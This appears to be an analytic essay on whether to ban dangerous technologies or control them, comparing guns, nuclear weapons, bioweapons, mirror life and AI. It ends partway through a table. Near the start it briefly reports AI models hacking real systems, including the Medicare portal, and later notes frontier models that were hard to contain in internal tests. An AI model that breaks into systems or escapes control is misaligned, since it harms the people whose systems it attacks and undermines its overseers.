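A government that makes its own nuclear weapons can order its staff to install locks on them, and it gains nothing by giving the public access. A company that sells guns or AI earns more when more people use its product, so it may not turn customers away unless a law requires it to. Its investors also expect it to keep producing. A government can stop making nuclear weapons without losing sales, although it may feel less safe.

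A gun can fire by accident but can't seek out a target, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of steps after its user's last instruction. Anthropic's own testers had started the models that attacked real companies during its misconfigured tests, so better checks on users wouldn't have helped. According to Homeland Security Newswire, news emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal. Such accidents call for safeguards that monitor what the model does as well as what the user asks. They also strengthen the case for not producing the most capable systems, because they can happen even when only trustworthy people have access.

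### Many small harms or one large one

Guns do most of their damage through many separate shootings, while the main danger from nuclear weapons is a single rare event. This affects how people can tell whether a control works.

Suppose two technologies each kill 10,000 people a year on average. The first kills them in separate incidents, while the second usually kills nobody but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. A law that cut the first risk by 10% would save about 1,000 people a year, and researchers would soon notice because the yearly total would vary by only about 100 by chance. A law that cut the second risk by 10% would raise the chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster from 95.1% to 95.6%, and nobody could tell from the record whether it had worked.

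AI could do harm through thousands of frauds and break-ins or through one engineered epidemic. Suppose the small misuses kill 5,000 people a year, and a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million adds an average of 5,000 more, for a total of 10,000. If better filters halved the small misuses while a new AI ability doubled the chance of the epidemic, the average would rise to 12,500, even though deaths would fall by half in nearly every year. A good record on everyday misuse is therefore little evidence that the larger danger is under control, and a country that judged AI only by that record could relax its controls while that danger was growing.

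Harm from AI might also build up gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's CISAC, compares AI more to nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, than to the war itself. It warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

### The case for treating AI like nuclear technology

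In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues that governments should own and control AI as they do nuclear weapons. He reasons that if the people who build AI believe it could threaten humanity, it belongs with the risks that societies refuse to leave to market competition. He says the developers cannot restrain themselves, because each fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish. He accepts that nuclear weapons require material and factories that are hard to hide, while the barriers to building advanced AI are falling every month, and he thinks this leaves less time to act.

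Daalder relies heavily on Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but Amodei's comparison with nuclear materials is conditional. Amodei thinks the best analogy at present is with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and he wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. He adds that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Daalder reports this condition at first, but later writes as if Amodei already considered AI comparably dangerous. Daalder also says that governments ask nothing of the companies, although California already requires large developers to publish their safety procedures.

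Daalder's point about competition is strong even without Amodei's testimony. His remedy is weaker, because buying one company wouldn't stop its rivals from competing.

### Testing the objections

In *Foreign Affairs*, two experts argue against using nuclear weapons as a model for governing AI. Their article, which Minval.az published in Russian translation, cites three differences: nuclear materials are easier to trace than the components of AI, states rather than companies developed and still control nuclear weapons, and nuclear technology has relatively few uses.

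Advanced chips, like nuclear materials, are scarce and physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them make this point. Few companies can make the chips, so governments have somewhere to intervene. One of the reviewed works argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as some nuclear treaties if they concentrated on hardware. So a reader who told Daalder that AI has no chokepoint at all was exaggerating.

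But chips are a weaker chokepoint than uranium. They emit no radiation that a detector could pick up. A company can also rent chips in another country over the internet, while a bomb maker needs physical access to the uranium. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel either. And the number of chips needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, inspectors who look for groups of 10,000 chips today would have to look for groups of 1,250 in three years. Chip controls may still slow a rival considerably, but Amodei exaggerates when he compares selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and selling enrichment equipment would be a closer comparison.

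State ownership is a difference, but a government could change it by law, as Daalder proposes. It is less clear that this would make AI safer. Governments owned the bombs that fell on Goldsboro, and a government programme employed Khan. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the nuclear analogy but finds it helpful as a warning about giving individuals too much power. One person can order an American nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Nationalising the company could just give that power to someone else. Amodei himself doubts that either companies or governments can safely have full control of AI.

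The biggest problem for the comparison is that the technologies have different uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear inspectors can usually tell a reactor from a bomb, although the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either. Nobody has yet drawn a comparable line between dangerous and peaceful uses of AI, which may differ only in the user's intention.

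Gibbons also observes that the harm from AI comes "downstream", when other people misuse a model that a company has released. She quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article's remark that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to such a public release. Guns do offer one, because a gun maker sells a working product to strangers and has little control over what they do with it. The history of gun control is therefore more useful here than that of nuclear arms control, although a gun maker can't monitor its customers as an AI company can.

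The *Foreign Affairs* article also argues that nuclear control gets too much credit. Sweden and Switzerland abandoned the bomb because of its cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies. Cost will deter fewer AI developers, because they hope to make a profit. The article adds that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. That may matter less than it seems, because the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed despite Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 24 years.

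### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Judging by their records, control of guns, nuclear weapons and AI is normally imperfect. Perfect safeguards for AI would require more than any government has achieved with simpler technologies. But we can't infer from these records how large the remaining risk from AI is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this risk depends partly on what developers do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the wide differences between models' safeguards support it.

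The comparison also can't show that a policy that worked for one technology will work for another. A waiting period may prevent some gun suicides, but someone planning a cyberattack can open an account early. Unlike nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors can't weigh what they are looking for. Hatz thinks such mismatches are worth finding because knowing in advance that a borrowed policy is unlikely to work is useful.

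Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how, in 1942, scientists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Earlier bombs had never done so but were far weaker, so the scientists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not.

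## Can a dangerous technology be kept from being produced?

If the 1942 calculation had shown that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, everyone's safety would have depended on every country holding back. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that the scientists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

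The central difficulty with non-production is that a ban is itself a safeguard that depends on fallible people. An inspector may overlook a factory, an official may take a bribe, or a government may decide that waiting is more dangerous than going ahead.

A ban does have the advantage of acting earlier. Someone who wants to misuse a stored weapon only has to get past its guards. If nobody has made the weapon, he first has to build one, which takes time, money and usually helpers, and any of these may give him away. While the ban holds, there is also nothing to steal or set off by accident. But if the ban fails, there may be few other safeguards in place. A bomb built in secret may not have a coded lock, and its makers won't report their accidents.

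A ban also has to hold everywhere, for as long as anyone knows how to make the technology. Jonathan Schell's *Reaching Zero* (The Nation, 2010) cites a US State Department estimate that about 50 countries without nuclear weapons could build them. Suppose all nuclear weapons are gone and each of 50 countries has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of secretly starting to build one. The chance that at least one country starts is about 5% a year, or 63% over 20 years. If inspectors stopped nine in ten of these attempts before they produced a bomb, the chance of a new bomb within 20 years would fall to about 10%. A fallible ban can still be worth having, but this one would depend heavily on its inspectors.

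### Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in Wired magazine that people give up some kinds of research altogether. Joy (2000) worried that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) might each produce things that copy themselves. He doubted that defences would work. A protective swarm of tiny machines, for example, might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

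Joy admitted that a ban would be hard to verify, especially when the forbidden work closely resembles legitimate work. Companies would do most of this research, so inspectors would have to look into their commercial secrets, and people would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) pointed out that nanotechnology comes out of countless separate efforts to make things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He supported only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building devices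 that can copy themselves in a natural environment. In *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he added that narrow limits won't solve the problem but will give people more time to develop defences.

Kurzweil took some comfort from the limited harm done by computer viruses, which he put at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. But a company can restore its files after a virus and learn from the attack, whereas deaths from an engineered plague can't be reversed. Kurzweil answered that society would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat, which assumes it would have enough time to respond.

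Other critics objected that a ban stops only the people who comply with it. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), asked how Joy would restrain every company, government and hidden group. He thought the plan was a utopian fantasy without coercion and a "frightening dystopia" with it. A reader commenting on dynomight's AI blog post *The second system problem* similarly argues that bans on harmful AI would mostly hold back ethical developers and leave the work to those who evade the rules.

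A ban can still hinder people who ignore it, because they rely on others who don't. A group that wants to build something illegal has to manage without universities, investors and most suppliers. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, because researchers mostly work in the open and want funding and prestige. How much a ban hinders a group depends on how much outside help the work requires. One man could make the gun that killed Shinzo Abe, but nobody can enrich uranium for a bomb alone in a workshop. The case for a ban is also weaker if defenders need the banned knowledge, since the ban would then hinder them more than it hindered attackers.

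### When a ban would need surveillance

The hardest case for a ban is Bostrom's world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. He imagines that the US government learns of this early and bans nuclear physics. It would have to close university departments without explaining why. Students would guess the secret and tell their friends, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries instead, but pieces of glass would remain everywhere.

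Bostrom argues that in such a world, governments would have to watch everyone. He describes a tag that people wear around their necks, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check whatever it flagged. He calculates that if this system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment. That is more than 8,300 people in a world of 8.3 billion. If a surveillance system stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. So even total surveillance would be fallible, and the officials who ran it could misuse it. Bostrom says he leaves out nearly all the arguments against such a system, and he regards it as an open question whether any technology this dangerous is waiting to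 be discovered.

He thinks surveillance this intrusive would be needed only if an individual or small group could cause mass destruction with widely available materials. Where the work depends on rare equipment or skills, he suggests narrower controls, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies. Strong global enforcement becomes necessary when governments themselves have good reasons to break the ban, because a government's surveillance of its citizens doesn't prevent it from building the weapon itself.

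Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, but he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium. Cheaper enrichment would lower the cost of nuclear power only slightly but make secret bomb factories easier to build. He, Joy and Kurzweil therefore agree that people should give up some narrow lines of work, although Joy would give up much more than Kurzweil.

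Sandberg reviews past bans, from Canada's ban on margarine to the worldwide bans on drugs. He finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide on the ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Some of the successes are also weak evidence that bans work. Most countries have banned the cloning of human babies, for example, but Sandberg attributes the success of these bans to very low demand.

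### Bans that people have tried

| What people agreed to give up | Who checked | How it held |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, under a 1972 convention | Nobody, because the convention has no inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 17 years |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | International inspectors, after South Africa had dismantled them | It has held for 35 years |
| Blinding laser weapons, under a 1995 protocol | Nobody | Mostly held, though some states developed lasers that dazzle people |
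| Mirror bacteria, through appeals by scientists | Nobody so far | Untested, because nobody can make them yet |

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. According to Joy, the reasoning was that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but once they existed, terrorists or hostile states could easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, then banned their development, production and stockpiling, but it included no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

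The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its own weapons programme behind an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who became one of the programme's senior scientists, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and nobody had logged this, so the next shift started the machinery without it. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after another scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

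Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief as well as exposed the Soviet programme. Negotiators spent several years on a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. Joy had predicted this conflict between verification and commercial secrecy a year earlier.

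The convention has probably still done some good. The United States destroyed its stockpile, so nobody could steal those weapons or release them by accident. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has slowed their spread, although he thinks the risk may now be growing. But the convention makes a necessary exception for research on defences, which leaves some of the dangerous material in existence. According to the FBI, the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an American army laboratory that did such research.

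South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up. The country dismantled them in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and revealed the programme in March 1993. IAEA inspectors checked the production records, measured the uranium and found no sign that any was missing. They also watched workers fill in the shafts dug for nuclear tests.

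South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons under unusually favourable conditions. The Cold War was ending, and the Cuban troops that South African forces had fought in Angola were leaving. The white government also expected to lose power and had reasons not to leave the bomb to its successors. Even after a state dismantles its weapons, it has to guard any nuclear material it keeps. South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, which reporters for the Center for Public Integrity estimated in 2015 at about 220 kilograms, enough for several bombs. In 2007 armed men broke into the site where the uranium was stored and shot an employee, though they did not reach it.

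### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Immune systems and the microbes that eat bacteria recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

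In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Some of them had spent years working towards the technology, as two signatories recount in Think Global Health. The scientists estimated that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could digest fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might thrive anyway.

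The proposed restraint is narrow, as Kurzweil wanted. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules without making anything that reproduces, and these could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The Straits Times article proposes allowing that work but limiting research aimed at mirror organisms and having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The hard part is deciding where research should stop. WHO (2026), in a February question-and-answer paper, says that mirror genomes and full sets of mirror proteins could be key steps towards mirror life, and that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria.

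So far, restraint on creating mirror life is mostly voluntary. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. It also quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct in which scientists and funders would promise not to create mirror bacteria.

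In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might try (quoted in BBC Science Focus). Mirror life still didn't exist in November, when RAND published Glickstein's (2026) *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Another RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, since a group of allies acting alone could provoke the competition it wants to avoid.

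Mirror life is a promising case for a ban because hardly anyone would profit from a mirror bacterium, and useful mirror molecules can be made without one. But so far nobody has had to give up anything they were able to make. A ban will face a harder test when a laboratory could finish the work in a year or two and suspects that a rival is about to.

### Could a disarmed world race to rearm?

A ban on nuclear weapons would have to hold during a war. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped the theory of nuclear deterrence, doubted that it could. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) observed that no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before World War II ended. A country that had disarmed would already know how to build them.

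He argued that "having the bomb" is a matter of degree, which depends on how many weapons a country could produce and how soon. He thought a responsible government would hide some fissile material in case others did the same, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. When war seemed likely, every former nuclear power would race to rebuild its weapons. The first to finish might bomb its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless they stopped.

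Official records support his worry about hidden material. The US Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) found a difference of 2.4 tonnes between the country's records and its measured stock. Measurement errors add up over decades of production, so the difference doesn't prove theft. But 2.4 tonnes is enough for 300 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each, and inspectors couldn't easily tell such an error from a secret reserve.

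Jonathan Schell thought that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could instead keep the peace. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed what became known as "weaponless deterrence", in which a country considering cheating would expect to gain nothing because others could rearm in response. In *Reaching Zero*, he describes a smooth path from a few hundred weapons to none, with some deterrence remaining even at zero. In *The Power of Abolition*, he accepts that if a great power such as Russia broke the ban, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

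The two men agree that countries could rebuild but disagree about how they would behave. Much depends on how long a country that cheated could stay ahead. Suppose every country needs 12 weeks to build its first bomb. One starts in secret, and the others find out after 8 weeks and start at once. The cheat has a bomb in week 12 and the others in week 20, so its lead equals the 8 weeks it went unnoticed. Inspectors who caught it after one week would cut that lead to one week.

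The cheat's lead grows if the honest countries lose their skills. If they now need a year to build a bomb, the cheat that went unnoticed for 8 weeks leads by 48 weeks. Christopher Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, thinks they could lose them. The United States struggled to relearn how to make the plutonium cores of its bombs, even though it still had thousands of warheads. Ford expects democracies to find it harder than dictatorships to maintain a programme they hope never to use. He also warns that countries might compete to rebuild fastest, and that an enemy could stop the rebuilding by destroying a few crucial factories. Schell's deterrent works best if every country can rebuild quickly, but that also lets a cheat build a bomb sooner.

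In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009) replies to Schelling that a few bombs can destroy cities but can't defeat an army, so a small lead would matter less than Schelling supposes. He also argues that only the United States and Russia could plausibly hide enough material, and that the great powers would never have disarmed without first improving their relations. This last point makes a disarmed world look safer by assuming that its main dangers are gone. Relations can worsen after the weapons are destroyed, and those between the United States and Russia have worsened since 2009.

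Schelling's comparison is also incomplete. In the nervous world he describes, leaders would have days or weeks before anyone could attack with a new bomb, whereas an American or Russian president today may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. He complained that advocates of disarmament had barely analysed which world is safer, and he didn't claim to have settled the question himself.

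Schell hoped that people would eventually see possessing nuclear weapons as a crime, as they now see slavery. He recognised that purely technical bans are reversible. But some people still practise slavery illegally, which shows the limits of such a change. Secret slaveholding does terrible harm to its victims but doesn't lead other countries to take up slavery again, whereas a secret nuclear arsenal might well lead them to rearm.

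### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to ban the development of superintelligence because they expect one built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, even if nobody misuses it. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they argue that the benefits of superintelligence are no reason to build it, since nobody would survive to enjoy them. They say a ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone, because few people own large numbers of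 advanced AI chips. Governments would have to check that nobody was using those chips to develop more capable models, and better checks would allow more other AI work to continue.

American rules on drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing have been cited as evidence that people can hold a technology back. These rules show that governments can slow an industry down, but each applies in only one country, and a patient who can't get a drug in the United States may get it elsewhere. A ban on superintelligence could fail because of a single exception. The prospects for such a ban are mixed by Sandberg's criteria. The data centres are large, expensive and visible, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but several companies and governments badly want what the data centres produce.

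If governments banned superintelligence until researchers learned to build it safely, somebody would still have to prevent unsafe versions after the ban was lifted. *The second system problem*, by dynomight, points out that a safe AI built by one developer doesn't stop a careless one from building an unsafe AI later. Preventing that might take laws, limits on hardware or a powerful AI acting as a guardian. People who reject a ban because nobody could enforce it face the same enforcement problem, unless they think safe systems could reliably contain unsafe ones.

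### Pauses and models kept inside companies

One developer has slowed down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), and he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

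The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic spends it making the model harder to steal or misuse, but that benefit would come from better safeguards, not from preventing the technology from being produced.

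Pausing release is different because the model already exists. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Internal use would keep the models away from most people who might misuse them, but an employee could still misuse one, a thief could copy it, or it could cause an accident on its own. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what it can do. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

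### What chip controls have slowed

US limits on exports of advanced AI chips are the closest thing so far to international control over who can produce leading models. The United States introduced broad controls on sales to China in October 2022. Chinese developers partly avoided them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly closed this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

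Losing that access could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). But four years of controls have not stopped Chinese companies from producing strong models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

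Chinese companies have also learned from American models by training their own on those models' answers, a method called distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers this the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because anyone can get the necessary access to a rival's model through an ordinary account or a reseller.

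A ban on superintelligence would use some of the same tools, but the politics could be very different. Current controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, so China has strong reasons to evade them and to make its own chips. It might accept limits that applied equally to American companies, especially if its leaders also feared losing control of the technology. But the United States would then also have to stop developing superintelligence, and let inspectors into its data centres to prove that it had stopped.

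## When is not producing a technology better than controlling it?

Even if a ban would work, it might not be justified, because the world might be better off with the technology. John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, makes the strongest moral case for doing without weapons, arguing that nobody should design them.

### Forge's case against designing weapons

A weapon's design lasts for as long as somebody keeps the plans, even after the individual weapons wear out. Forge points out in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) that enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult that the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BCE. So even if a designer has a good reason to create a weapon, other people may go on using it long after that reason has gone.

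Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 assault rifle in the 1940s to protect the Soviet Union. In 2006 he told The Times that he didn't worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that it upset him to see peaceful people killed with them. Forge is willing to accept that North Vietnam used the rifle in a just war. But Soviet soldiers also carried it in Afghanistan, and al-Qaeda's fighters used it in Iraq.

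The physicist Leo Szilard urged the Allies to study the atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By 1945, when the Manhattan Project had working bombs, it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having one. Szilard and several colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited, but the US government dropped two on Japanese cities. The world's thermonuclear arsenals now use the Nagasaki bomb's method of detonation.

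Forge builds his argument on cases like these:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. So it is wrong knowingly to give others the means to harm people, unless that harm is justified.
3. A weapon's design gives the means to harm to anyone who can copy it, now or later.
4. Designers cannot know how people will use their designs in the future.
5. So designers cannot justify their work.

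Forge doubts that designers can avoid the risk by working only on defensive, precision or deterrent weapons. He thinks there are no defensive weapons. When President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983, Soviet leaders saw it as a way for the United States to attack first and then stop the retaliation. Precision bombs help a pilot who wants to spare a hospital, but also one who wants to hit it. Weapons built for deterrence can end up in a war, as when the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had deterred the Soviet Union and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

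Forge's position has become stricter. An early article, *The Morality of weapons research*, describes his account as "not, however, absolutist". The 2007 essay tells young scientists never to do weapons research in peacetime but allows it under an immediate threat of aggression. The scientists would keep the patents and license them only until the threat had passed, when any remaining weapons would be destroyed. Forge admitted that this might be utopian. His 2019 book allows no exceptions. Leveringhaus's review sums up the book's verdict on inventing and improving weapons as "neither morally permissible nor excusable".

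The stricter view fits his argument better. An immediate threat, like the one Szilard was responding to, makes it more likely that the first use of a weapon will be just, but it doesn't make later uses any easier to predict.

### Four replies to Forge

The most obvious reply is that people need weapons to defend themselves. Jai Galliott, who studies military ethics at the University of New South Wales, makes this case against Forge in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021). He argues that a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would leave countries without a defence against other countries' autonomous weapons. He also thinks AI could make weapons less harmful, for example by recognising a Red Cross symbol and calling off a strike.

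Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. He objects only to designing new weapons, because people can reproduce a design at other times and places. The Soviet Union later used T-34s to suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. His argument rules out inventing weapons, but it can allow a country to produce existing ones in a just war. This is awkward, because if Soviet designers had followed his advice in the 1930s, the factories would have had no T-34 to build.

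Forge's argument also has a gap. He says providing a new means of harm is justified only if there is good reason to believe it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He then argues that no designer can have good reason to believe her weapon will have only justified uses. But a weapon with some unjustified uses can still prevent more harm than it causes. The T-34 may well have done so, given what a German victory would have meant.

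The designer can't know this in advance, but she also can't know what will happen if she refuses. Forge answers that, in his system of morality, people are not to blame for failing to prevent harm. His conclusion depends on that principle as much as on our ignorance of the future. The principle is easier to accept for an engineer, who can take another job, than for a government, which has a duty to protect its citizens.

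A second reply is that if one designer refuses, someone else will build the weapon anyway. Galliott warns that if responsible manufacturers withdraw, a less reputable one may take over. Forge responds that if everyone agreed to a ban, there would be no such weapons, but that doesn't help if some people won't agree.

Refusing to produce a technology can still make a difference, because someone else may take years to produce it or never do so. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), Forge suggests that without the Manhattan Project there might never have been nuclear weapons, since only a war could have justified the expense. That seems optimistic, given how useful governments have since found them. But the first Soviet bomb copied an American design, so an American refusal would probably at least have delayed it.

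People also object that the blame belongs to whoever misuses the weapon. Forge partly agrees. German killing squads shot at least a million people in the Soviet Union, many of them with a carbine based on Paul Mauser's 1898 design, and Forge doesn't hold Mauser responsible for those murders. He holds designers responsible for providing a means to kill, and for particular killings only if they had reason to expect that people would use their weapon in that conflict. This seems fair, since a dealer who knew that a buyer planned to commit murder is still guilty of selling him the gun. But a government deciding whether to allow a technology has to consider how many people will die as well as who is to blame.

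Galliott's last objection is that Forge's reasoning would also count against cars, which kill people too. Forge replies that designers are always responsible only for an object's primary purpose, meaning what they designed it to do. A terrorist can drive a truck into a crowd, but nobody designed the truck for that. Forge thinks weapons are the only objects whose primary purpose is to kill. His case against weapons research therefore covers autonomous weapons but not a general-purpose AI model, even if a user could plan a massacre with it.

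Forge has a different test for dual-use research, which people can use for both good and harm. Scientists should justify the project as if the harmful use were its main aim, and count a good use in its favour only if it prevents harm. The developer of an AI model could cite the medicines the model might help discover, but not its profits or its value as entertainment. The developer would still have to weigh the harm prevented against the harm caused.

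### Counting expected deaths

In another chapter of the same book, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas sets out a procedure for weighing them. The decision-maker lists the options and the possible results of each, then estimates how likely and how good or bad each result is. To find an option's expected value, the decision-maker multiplies each result's value by its probability and adds up the products. The procedure is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

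Douglas imagines a scientist who could find out how to make a bird flu virus spread through the air between people. The work has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. On average it would save 2,500 lives and lead to 5,000 deaths, so she should not do it. By the same reasoning, she should go ahead if the chance of an attack were below 2.5%.

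The same method can compare a ban on production with controlled production. Suppose a technology saves 1,000 lives a year under strict controls, but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster. A ban would give up those 1,000 lives. It is the better choice if

share of the risk removed × yearly chance of disaster × deaths in a disaster

is greater than 1,000. A perfect ban would remove all the risk. A more realistic one might remove only 40%, because some people would build the technology in secret.

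| Deaths in a disaster | Expected deaths per year without a ban | A perfect ban prevents | A ban that removes 40% of the risk prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100, so production is better | 40, so production is better |
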